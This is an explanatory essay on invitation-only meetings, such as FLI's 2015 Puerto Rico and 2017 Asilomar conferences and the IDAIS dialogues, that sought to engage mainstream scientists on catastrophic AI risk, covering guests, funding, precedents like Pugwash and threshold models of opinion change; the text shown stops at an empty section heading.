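# Meetings designed to bring mainstream scientists into the discussion of AI risk

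## Why organisers turned to closed meetings of scientists

Since 2015 a few organisers have brought established scientists together in private to discuss whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The organisers wanted to reach mainstream scientists, which here means researchers with standing in an established field who did not come from groups that exist to study AI risk. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk often have in mind superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. They also worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend.

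The organisers used convenings, which are invitation-only meetings meant to get a chosen group to reach a shared position or start working together. The most important are two held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that dates from 2014, and a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FLI held its first in Puerto Rico in 2015 and a larger one in 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. IDAIS, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists, began in 2023 and had reached its fifth meeting by April 2026.

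| Date | Place | Organiser | People | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | San Juan, Puerto Rico | FLI | about 80 | Open letter and list of research priorities |
| January 2017 | Asilomar, California | FLI | about 160 | 23 Asilomar AI Principles |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Four senior scientists, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation | 19 signatories | Statement calling for coordinated global action on AI safety |
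| March 2024 | Beijing | Safe AI Forum | 24 signatories | Statement on red lines, kinds of AI behaviour or use that must never be allowed |
| September 2024 | Venice | Safe AI Forum and Berggruen Institute | 31 signatories | Statement calling AI safety a global public good |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 signatories | Statement on AI deception and human control |
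| April 2026 | London | Safe AI Forum and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | – | Statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The figures for 2015 and 2017 count the people named beside the group photographs in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) and Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). The figures for the dialogues count the signatories named in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. These signatory counts are rough guides to attendance, since people can sign without attending. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives no number for London.

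### Where AI researchers stood before 2015

The best single record of what senior AI researchers thought before these meetings comes from their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI asked the 25 members to consider what success in AI would look like, when it might come and how it would affect society. It also asked them to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. AAAI traced those fears to I. J. Good, a statistician who had written about an "intelligence explosion", and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who had written about a "singularity". It also mentioned popular films.

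The panel worked in three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law. AAAI's page lists Milind Tambe's group under "potentially disruptive advances", though the chairs later described its subject as shorter-term challenges. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

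The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) described an intelligence explosion as a possible future in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The worry is that each machine could build a better successor, and the cycle might leave human designers behind. Overall, the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on control suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

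Members still felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" that distinguished its different kinds, so that technical work could help assess how likely each was.

The report is limited evidence of what the group thought. It is the chairs' summary of a group that AAAI's leadership had assembled, and Horvitz and Selman recorded no vote and named no dissenters. It does show what prominent AI researchers were content to have published on their behalf in 2009. The chairs attributed the concern about losing control to members of the public, novelists and futurists, and wrote that the group on control faulted these people for dwelling on radical outcomes while overlooking ordinary ones.

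Five years later, Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included loss of control of AI among eighteen topics proposed for a long-running programme at Stanford University. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would help. Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or it might offer guidance on making them less likely, and either result would reduce anxiety. Horvitz still expected the harm from delaying useful AI to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced.

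Selman reported a bigger shift in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Puerto Rico meeting. Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had felt no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and struck its members as alarmist. Selman wrote that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work, so older methods for reasoning and planning could at last be used on real input. Selman put no number on the fraction and, as a co-organiser of the meeting, was not a neutral observer. Still, if the account is right, progress in AI had changed some researchers' minds before FLI invited anyone.

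By Selman's account, there was still no agreement about what to do. That partly explains why organisers chose a meeting. Another book by an outsider would have met the same suspicion as the earlier ones, whereas researchers might listen to each other. FLI's stated goal for Puerto Rico was to identify research directions that would help people get the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls, which was milder than trying to convert researchers. Horvitz and Selman both joined the scientific organising committee.

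### Asilomar 1975 and Pugwash

Biologists had once done something similar. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different sources (recombinant DNA), and nobody could fully predict how the products would behave. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins, and sequences from viruses that could cause cancer.

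In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. The letter also called for a meeting, and three working groups reviewed the hazards beforehand, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised the meeting, whereas the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect the following month, was an agreement between states.

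*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles the participants adopted: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants also agreed on four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* ranks as the most significant outcome. The meeting became a model because a profession had paused some of its own work, met for four days, and produced rules that a laboratory could follow.

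*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an important discussion at a 1971 summer school in Erice, Sicily, two years before the conference on nucleic acids where the usual account starts, and where participants decided to make their concerns public. Berg lectured at Erice on joining viral DNA, and some eighty people sat up until about midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards. The date matters for anyone who wants to copy Asilomar, because if concern had been spreading through informal talk since 1971, the 1975 meeting gave that concern a form and some rules, and deserves less credit for creating it. Historians have also studied the mythmaking about the whole debate, for instance in *A Controversy On Tape*.

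People disagree about whether the limits were sensible. The biologist Sydney Brenner mocked the US guidelines that followed, according to a reader's comment below Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a blogger's account of the 2017 meeting. Brenner joked that, by the guidelines' logic, lion DNA would need stricter handling than cat DNA because lions are more dangerous to people. Another reader replied that caution was reasonable when so little was known about what most genes did. A comment thread can't settle the question, but rules that look excessive in hindsight may have been sound given what was known at the time.

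Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar in 2009 partly for its symbolism, but they knew the comparison with the biologists' meeting was loose and listed the differences. The biologists had faced a fast-moving technique and met during a moratorium, while AI scientists in 2009 openly called their own progress disappointing. By 2015 Selman no longer thought progress was slow. He stressed instead that recombinant DNA experiments had posed immediate risks, which physical containment did much to reduce. He thought the AI community might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed and had many other uses. He considered it more promising to agree on safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable bounds.

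The other model was the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. They were a form of track 2 dialogue, meaning talks on matters of state between people who do not represent their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) studied Pugwash more closely than any other precedent in *International AI safety dialogues*, their guide for organisers of talks between American and Chinese researchers. Fynn Heide also helped to organise the first IDAIS meeting, and the guide has the same date as the announcement of that meeting's statement.

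Pugwash kept scientists in contact when their governments were hostile to each other. Its admirers credit it with much more, including helping to prepare the ground for arms control treaties, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The signatories of the 2024 Beijing statement took a generous view of the Cold War, writing that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Guest and colleagues write more cautiously that international networks of experts "seem to have been helpful" in nuclear arms control, and the historians they draw on describe a messier institution than Pugwash's admirers do.

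Pugwash rested on the claim that scientists, because they are scientists, can set national loyalties aside. The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse treat this claim as partly a myth. Participants could not give up their allegiances at the table, and Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American ones did. Kraft and Sachse nevertheless think the myth was useful, since it may have preserved enough goodwill to keep the project going through periods of rancour. Pugwash also seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans regarded as biased towards communism. Other critics found it too anti-communist. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided engaging with Pugwash for fear of political attack.

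Both models put scientists in charge, but they differed on secrecy, and the AI organisers followed Pugwash. Journalists attended Asilomar in 1975, and Berg later argued that their presence had made the recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the conference as secretive. FLI kept the media out of Puerto Rico. To encourage candid discussion, it also imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the same rule for talks between Chinese and American researchers, adding that a good proposal can become controversial merely because people know who made it. They concede that confidentiality can reduce accountability in harmful ways. It also makes the results harder to judge, because outsiders see the signed text and the guest list but very little of how anyone's opinion changed.

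### Four things a changed view can mean

Organisers and journalists sometimes report that a meeting changed scientists' views. This claim can mean at least four things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Private belief: how likely and how serious a scientist thinks catastrophic AI risk is, when nobody is listening. An anonymous survey before and after the meeting would be good evidence.
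2. Willingness to speak: whether the scientist will discuss the risk openly, sign a letter about it or talk to a reporter. The public record shows this directly.
3. Beliefs about colleagues: how many of them the scientist thinks take the risk seriously, and how they would react to someone who said so. Someone has to ask.
4. Work: what the scientist researches, teaches, supervises or funds. Papers and grants leave a trail.

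A closed meeting can change what scientists say in public without changing their own estimate of the risk or their research. For example, a hypothetical robotics professor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent. She has never mentioned it because she guesses that one colleague in ten would take the idea seriously and that the others would think less of her. At a closed meeting, she hears people she admires say that they are worried. None of their arguments is new to her and her estimate stays at 5 per cent, but she now guesses that half of her colleagues share the concern. When a journalist rings the following month, she says on the record that the risk deserves study, although her laboratory continues to design robot hands as before.

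The meeting changed what she thought her colleagues believed, which made her more willing to speak. Her private belief and her work stayed the same, though anyone who read the interview would conclude that the meeting had converted her. This effect is different from persuasion but perhaps important, since her interview may alter what other researchers think their own colleagues believe.

A real signature can mislead in the same way. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles that came out of the 2017 meeting. One of them advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. In comments collected in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), Weld agreed with it as a matter of scientific caution but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more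 about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill. Someone counting signatures would group him with people who thought superintelligence was the most important problem in the world.

Scientists can also change what they work on without changing what they believe. A computer scientist may take up research on proving that a program will behave as specified because the mathematics is interesting or a grant is available, while still thinking the catastrophe scenarios are far-fetched. Similarly, members of the AAAI panel doubted in 2009 that people would lose control of intelligent machines, but still recommended more research on verifying the machines' behaviour.

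## Aims, guests and programme of the 2015 and 2017 meetings

### What the organisers wanted

FLI did not announce the Puerto Rico meeting until it was over, so every public statement of its aims dates from afterwards, when the organisers knew how it had turned out. In *AI Conference*, Galef (2015) reported on 11 January, six days after the guests went home, that the goal had been to identify promising directions for research. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) has the same wording and is dated 2 January, the day the guests arrived, but it describes the meeting in the past tense, so FLI must have written it later.

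Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led FLI, described the aim more broadly in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), writing that FLI was engaging many of the world's leading AI researchers to discuss the future of their field. The questions he listed resemble the titles of the conference sessions. They included what happens to people if machines gradually take their jobs, and when, if ever, machines will beat people at all intellectual tasks. Tegmark was more interested in what people would do about AI than in what they thought about it.

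Tegmark returned to this in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, also titled *Life 3.0*, quotes him as wanting to move the conversation "from worrying to working", with researchers agreeing on projects they could start right away instead of bickering about how worried to be. The guide also describes the main purpose of the Puerto Rico meeting as making AI safety more mainstream, a purpose that does not appear in either of FLI's January 2015 notices.

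These aims are compatible, but different evidence would show whether each was met. A good list of research topics would meet the first even if nobody changed their mind. The second, making the subject mainstream, required changing what researchers would say in public and what they thought their colleagues would tolerate. Neither aim required anyone to raise their private estimate of the risk, and Tegmark seems to have chosen his formula to avoid arguing over how large the risk is.

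By the end of the year, FLI was describing the meeting more as an event that had won researchers over to AI safety. In FLI's annual review, *2015*, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone" had signed the open letter. The first claim is about AI researchers in general, but the second is about the guests, many of whom had been thinking about AI safety for years, as the guest list shows.

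FLI was vaguer about the aim of the 2017 meeting. Conn described it as a sequel at which people from several fields would discuss the opportunities and challenges of AI and the steps that would make it beneficial. According to SuperSummary, Tegmark wrote in his book that the purpose was to produce a set of principles with very broad support. FLI's announcement of the conference mentions the principles only as an outcome.

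### The hosts and the money

None of FLI's five founders was an established AI researcher. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists, Meia Chita-Tegmark did research in developmental psychology, Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics, and Jaan Tallinn was an engineer who had helped build Skype. Their backgrounds were a handicap if Selman was right that AI researchers had discounted earlier warnings partly because they came from outsiders.

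FLI set up a scientific organising committee made up of Tegmark and ten other people, nine of them from AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook together. Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific gatherings. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, also joined, as did Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. The tenth was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT. FLI has not explained these choices, but it probably thought sceptical professors would accept an invitation more readily from Russell and Norvig than from Tegmark, a physicist with a new charity. FLI's own people, including four of its founders, handled the local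 arrangements.

Norvig and Horvitz were on the committee for the 2015 meeting, but neither appears in the participant list or among the names that the Future of Life Institute printed beside the group photograph. They may have helped with the planning and been unable to travel, or they may have done little more than allow their names to be used. Both served again in 2017, when the committee had shrunk to seven members. Norvig attended that meeting and sat on a panel about automation. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, is again missing from the published names and may have attended neither meeting.

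The money came mostly from people who already took the risk seriously. For Puerto Rico, FLI credited funding and organisational support to Tallinn, to itself and to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations. In 2017 Conn thanked five sponsors:

- Jaan Tallinn
- Elon Musk, who had given FLI $10 million in 2015
- Alexander Tamas, whose name was on a research fellowship in machine superintelligence at Oxford
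- the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had helped to pay for FLI's first research grants
- the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre backed by the US National Science Foundation

Only the last of these was an ordinary scientific body. Its director, the MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, attended both meetings. FLI did not say how much each sponsor gave to either conference.

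### Who came

Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains short biographies of 77 guests, which allow a rough count by profession. The table below puts each guest in one group. One group covers four organisations devoted to risk from advanced technology: FLI, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It includes anyone who founded or worked for one of them, whatever other job they held. Everyone else is grouped by main occupation. Lawyers and policy staff at AI companies count with the companies, as do people with posts in both a company and a university. Doctoral students who worked on AI count as academics.

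FLI's 2017 conference page gives affiliations only for people on the programme, so the last column covers the 51 people named in the main conference programme. The middle column does the same for 2015 so that the two meetings can be compared.

| Group | 2015 guests | 2015 speakers and panellists | 2017 speakers and panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| AI companies | 14 | 5 | 15 |
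| Organisations devoted to risk | 19 | 4 | 8 |
| Economics | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Law, ethics and policy | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Other sciences | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Funders and investors | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 77 | 29 | 51 |

Some of these classifications are arguable, but moving a few people would not change the overall pattern. Robin Hanson is counted as an economist but was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tallinn is grouped with the risk organisations he founded, though he also paid for much of the meeting.

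In 2015, a quarter of the guests came from organisations that existed to study this kind of risk, almost as many as came from academic AI. Four of the 20 AI academics were doctoral students, among them Paul Christiano, who already blogged about AI, and Nicholas Hay, whose biography mentions a longstanding interest in AI systems that learn to share human values. Another of the academics was Vernor Vinge, a novelist associated with the "singularity" and by then a retired professor of computer science. The remaining 15 or so were senior academics who fit the usual idea of a mainstream scientist, including Russell, who had himself been making the case for concern.

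Only four of the 29 named speakers and panellists came from the risk organisations. Half of the academics in AI and all five economists appeared on the programme. At least in the formal sessions, the staff of the risk organisations mostly listened to better-known people.

Of the 14 people in the companies row, 11 worked for Google, including DeepMind, and the other three came from two start-ups. Some of the Google guests worked in policy, law or communications rather than research.

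No single list of the 2015 guests is complete. Seven people named beside the photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, have no biography, and five people with biographies are missing from the photograph. The lists also don't show whom FLI invited but did not come, and FLI has not published the refusals. Researchers who thought the subject silly may have declined.

#### The larger meeting in 2017

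For Asilomar, Conn named 156 people as either in the group photograph or missing from it. Two more, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, appear only on the programme. Of the 77 people with biographies from the 2015 meeting, 46 returned in 2017. People from the risk organisations were the most likely to return. Of these, 15 of 19 did, compared with 13 of the 20 AI academics.

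Around 110 of the 158 guests were new, including some important AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University were two of the leading figures in deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Andrew Ng led AI research at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Others included Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, Daniela Rus of MIT and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Newcomers from outside AI included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the philosopher of mind David Chalmers.

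The corporate guests also worked for a wider range of employers, with speakers in 2017 from Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Baidu and OpenAI as well as Google. At least 21 of the 158 guests, and probably a few more, belonged to one of the four risk organisations, a share well below the quarter they made up in Puerto Rico. These organisations were still prominent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted with satisfaction in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels.

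The new guests also make the 2017 meeting a better test than the first. LeCun had been part of a group from Facebook that tried to talk Musk out of his fears over dinner in November 2014, according to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Etzioni had used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss dystopian views of AI. Such guests could at least expose people worried about AI to serious disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, another leading figure in deep learning, is on neither list. Neither is Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, who told Harris at a conference in 2018 that Harris had made up the danger.

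The biggest gap in the guest lists was China. None of the 77 biographies from 2015 describes a researcher based there, and no speaker in 2017 had a post at a Chinese university or institute. Ng came closest, but he worked for Baidu from California. Nobody at either meeting could find out how researchers in China saw the problem, or whether they would accept what the guests agreed.

### What happened in the sessions

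Both conferences opened with an evening reception, then ran for two and a half days with five main sessions of about three hours each. A typical session in Puerto Rico had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion.

The first session there, on Saturday morning, gave an overview, with one talk on each of the meeting's four themes. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on law and Brynjolfsson on economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, spoke on how and when people might create human-level AI. Russell, himself a mainstream AI researcher, then spoke on the long-term future of AI.

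The Saturday afternoon session covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting the damage to jobs. The speakers were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford.

The Sunday morning session discussed whether, when and how human-level AI would come. One possible route was whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon spoke. Under the programme, the panel was to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon.

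The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered what an explosion might lead to, what people could do now to improve the odds of a good outcome, and whether anyone could contain the resulting system or make it friendly. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, gave a talk, as did Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Shanahan, Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Three of the four people on the programme from risk organisations appeared in this session. A banquet on the beach followed.

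Monday morning's talks covered law and ethics. In an example from the programme, self-driving cars would halve the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, but their manufacturers would face 16,000 lawsuits and receive no thanks. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement; Heather Roff, who worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, a former consumer protection official.

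The 2017 meeting at Asilomar kept the order of the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. It opened with keynotes on progress since 2015, followed by sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law, policy and ethics. Superintelligence was again fourth of five, on the afternoon of the second full day. The order is natural, since it makes sense to discuss whether anyone can build a machine that matches human ability before discussing machines that far exceed it. It also gave people who found superintelligence embarrassing a day and a half to talk about more ordinary subjects first. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Tegmark recalled that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but said that by the time of Bostrom's session in Puerto Rico people were ready to listen to each other. He did not say that he had arranged the programme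 to produce that effect.

The superintelligence session in 2017 had two panels. The first had nine members, including Bostrom, Musk, Russell, Hassabis, Harris and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Metz, the moderator asked each in turn whether superintelligence was possible, and everyone said yes until Musk jokingly said no. The audience laughed because they knew what he thought. The second panel discussed what technical research would improve the chances of a good outcome. Its six members included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Nate Soares of MIRI.

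LeCun and Etzioni had spoken that morning in the session on human-level AI, and Ng had sat on a panel about automation the day before, but none of the three was on either superintelligence panel. The panelists included Selman and Chalmers, who were not zealots, and anyone could presumably ask a question from the floor. But the best-known doubters did not argue with Bostrom on stage about the claim that divided them.

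A two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants preceded the 2017 conference, and some of its sessions were blunter than the conference itself. One panel debated whether an AI that improves itself would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. Another, billed as a "red team", discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, sat on it with Yudkowsky, Amodei, Jan Leike and Eric Drexler. The workshop brought academics funded to study AI safety together with the people who had worried about it longest. It might have changed more minds than the conference, but its participants had already chosen to work on the subject.

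### Breakout sessions and the ban on press

Both meetings set aside time in the afternoon away from the stage. On both full days in Puerto Rico, guests had two and a quarter hours after lunch for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", followed by coffee and 15 minutes of reports to the whole group. At Asilomar they had two hours each afternoon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), some of the small groups at Asilomar looked for basic principles that everyone could accept. Their discussions fed into the Asilomar Principles.

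If the meetings changed what researchers believed about each other, it may well have happened in these hours, because a professor is more likely to admit a worry or doubt among six people on a beach than on a panel in front of 80. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended in 2017, told FLI that the people had interested him more than the content, because he already knew many of the arguments. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) replied that most of the guests FLI had spoken to seemed to feel the same about the people and the conversations.

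FLI's confidentiality rules in 2015 were stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which it cited. It kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without their permission, even with the name removed. A Google researcher could therefore say that AI might be dangerous, or that Bostrom's arguments were nonsense, without the remark being reported in the press.

For the 2017 meeting, at Asilomar, FLI called its confidentiality rule a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). It again published talks only with the speaker's approval, but most speakers agreed, and videos of most talks and panels are online. A blogger who attended also published a long account. Outsiders have little more than slides from the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico.

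The small groups left no such record from either year. Tegmark's claim that people in Puerto Rico became ready to listen rests on his own memory, and he ran the meeting. Nobody can compare what a guest said on Saturday with what they said on Monday, and guests who were bored or unpersuaded have had little reason to write about the meeting.

An anonymous survey before and after would have shown, without harming candour, whether opinions changed. The New Yorker reported that a survey in Puerto Rico gathered opinions on how long it would take to build an AI that reasons indistinguishably from a person. That question is about timing, and a single round of answers cannot show whether the meeting changed them.

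FLI made more use of surveys at the third meeting in the series, held in Puerto Rico in January 2019. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) describes a programme devoted to AGI. The organisers built panels around the questions that had most divided participants in a survey, and guests voted electronically on what to do next. The speakers included Tiejun Huang of Peking University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two people from the Chinese company Tencent, so by then FLI had begun to fill the gap in its earlier guest lists.

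### Complaints about the guest list

Critics thought that the wrong people had been invited, or too few kinds of people. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) welcomed the sentiments in the Asilomar Principles but called them "Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that hardly anyone could object to them. They wanted the broader public debate their title describes. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, had himself been a guest at Asilomar, so the criticism was not simply resentment at being left out. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) counted the principles among many driven by industry and used the history of biotechnology to argue that they had democratic limits.

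A sharper complaint is that FLI favoured rich technologists and people who were already worried about AI risk. The guest lists partly support this. The first meeting had Musk, a hedge fund partner and two people from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. The second had Musk again, along with Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the billionaire investor Nicolas Berggruen. Both meetings spent a whole session on automation and jobs, but neither programme lists anyone from a trade union.

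Some of the speakers at Asilomar had jobs that involved challenging powerful institutions, including Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI. Lin counted Romero and the economist Jeffrey Sachs among his favourite speakers because such people did not usually take part in conversations about AI. He was also glad to find the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt there, because he thought films shape public opinion of AI. In the same interview he praised the gathering as a "nexus of luminaries and industry captains".

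The criticism that the guests were already worried about AI fits the 2015 meeting better than the 2017 one. An organiser who wants sceptics to hear the case for concern has to invite people who can make it, but 19 out of 77 is more than that requires. By 2017 the risk organisations made up a smaller share of a larger group, and well-known doubters had joined. The criticism about wealth fits 2017 better, because that meeting had far more powerful business figures.

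FLI seems never to have directly answered the complaint about its guest lists. Its stated purpose suggests the defence that a meeting of people who build AI will naturally be full of those people and the executives who employ them. This is a stronger defence for a list of research topics than for principles about shared prosperity and human values, on which computer scientists have no special authority. FLI did give its critics a hearing in its November 2017 podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, in which Conn interviewed both men and asked, among other things, how the public could have a say as technology companies grew more powerful.

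## How the meetings made agreement visible

At FLI's first two meetings, guests could find out what their colleagues thought about AI risk, which is what made the imaginary robotics professor willing to speak. Social scientists had spent decades studying this effect, mostly in riots and revolutions.

### How a shared view can stay hidden

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. It can last for years because each person takes the others' silence as disagreement. The economist Timur Kuran studied one of its causes, preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want or believe because you expect to suffer for being honest. He used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, so each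 underestimated how many others felt the same way.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already modeled such surprises in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person chooses between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then joins too. Anyone who knew all the thresholds could calculate how many people would end up joining.

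Suppose ten AI researchers each privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 per cent. Each would say in public that the risk deserves study, but only after enough other people had said so. The boldest needs to hear one other person say it, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs ten. If nobody speaks first, all ten stay quiet, and a journalist who phoned them would conclude that they were not worried.

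Then the president of their professional society, who is not one of the ten, says at a conference that the risk deserves study. That one voice is enough for the boldest researcher to speak. Two voices are enough for the second researcher, and the chain continues until the president and nine researchers have spoken, which is enough for the last. All ten researchers have now spoken, and each still puts the risk at 5 per cent.

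A small change in one person's threshold can break the chain. If the second researcher needs three voices instead of two, the president speaks, the boldest researcher follows, and everyone else stays silent because they need at least three voices. The average threshold rises only from 5.5 to 5.6, but the number of researchers who speak falls from ten to one. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100, in which raising one person's threshold from one to two reduces a riot of 100 people to a single rioter. With a second prominent endorser, all ten researchers would speak, so an organiser has good reason to invite more than one.

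Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the threshold model is much better at explaining a cascade afterwards than at predicting one. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traced one of the main strands of the debate about the Arab Spring to models of this kind. Since tiny differences in thresholds produce very different outcomes, a theorist can fit the model to either an uprising or continued silence. Nobody measured AI researchers' thresholds in 2015 either. The model describes one way a meeting could have worked, but other evidence has to show whether it did.

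The ten researchers in the example would act the same way if they privately thought the risk was negligible but did not want to look irresponsible once others had spoken. People can overstate their concern in public as well as hide it, so a wave of endorsements is weak evidence of private belief.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies work partly by creating common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. If an organiser posts each of the ten researchers a sealed letter reporting that the other nine are worried, each knows the truth but can't be sure that the others have read or believed their letters. Each may therefore still expect to be alone in speaking out. If the organiser instead reads the letter aloud to all ten in one room, each can see the others hearing it.

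Chwe also found that Granovetter's result, in which one person's threshold can determine whether a whole group acts, depends heavily on assuming that people never communicate in both directions. Two researchers who would each speak up if one other person did will both stay silent if they can only watch each other, but over dinner they can agree to speak up together. A residential meeting with long free afternoons allows such conversations, while an exchange of published papers mostly doesn't.

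### The postdoc and the professor

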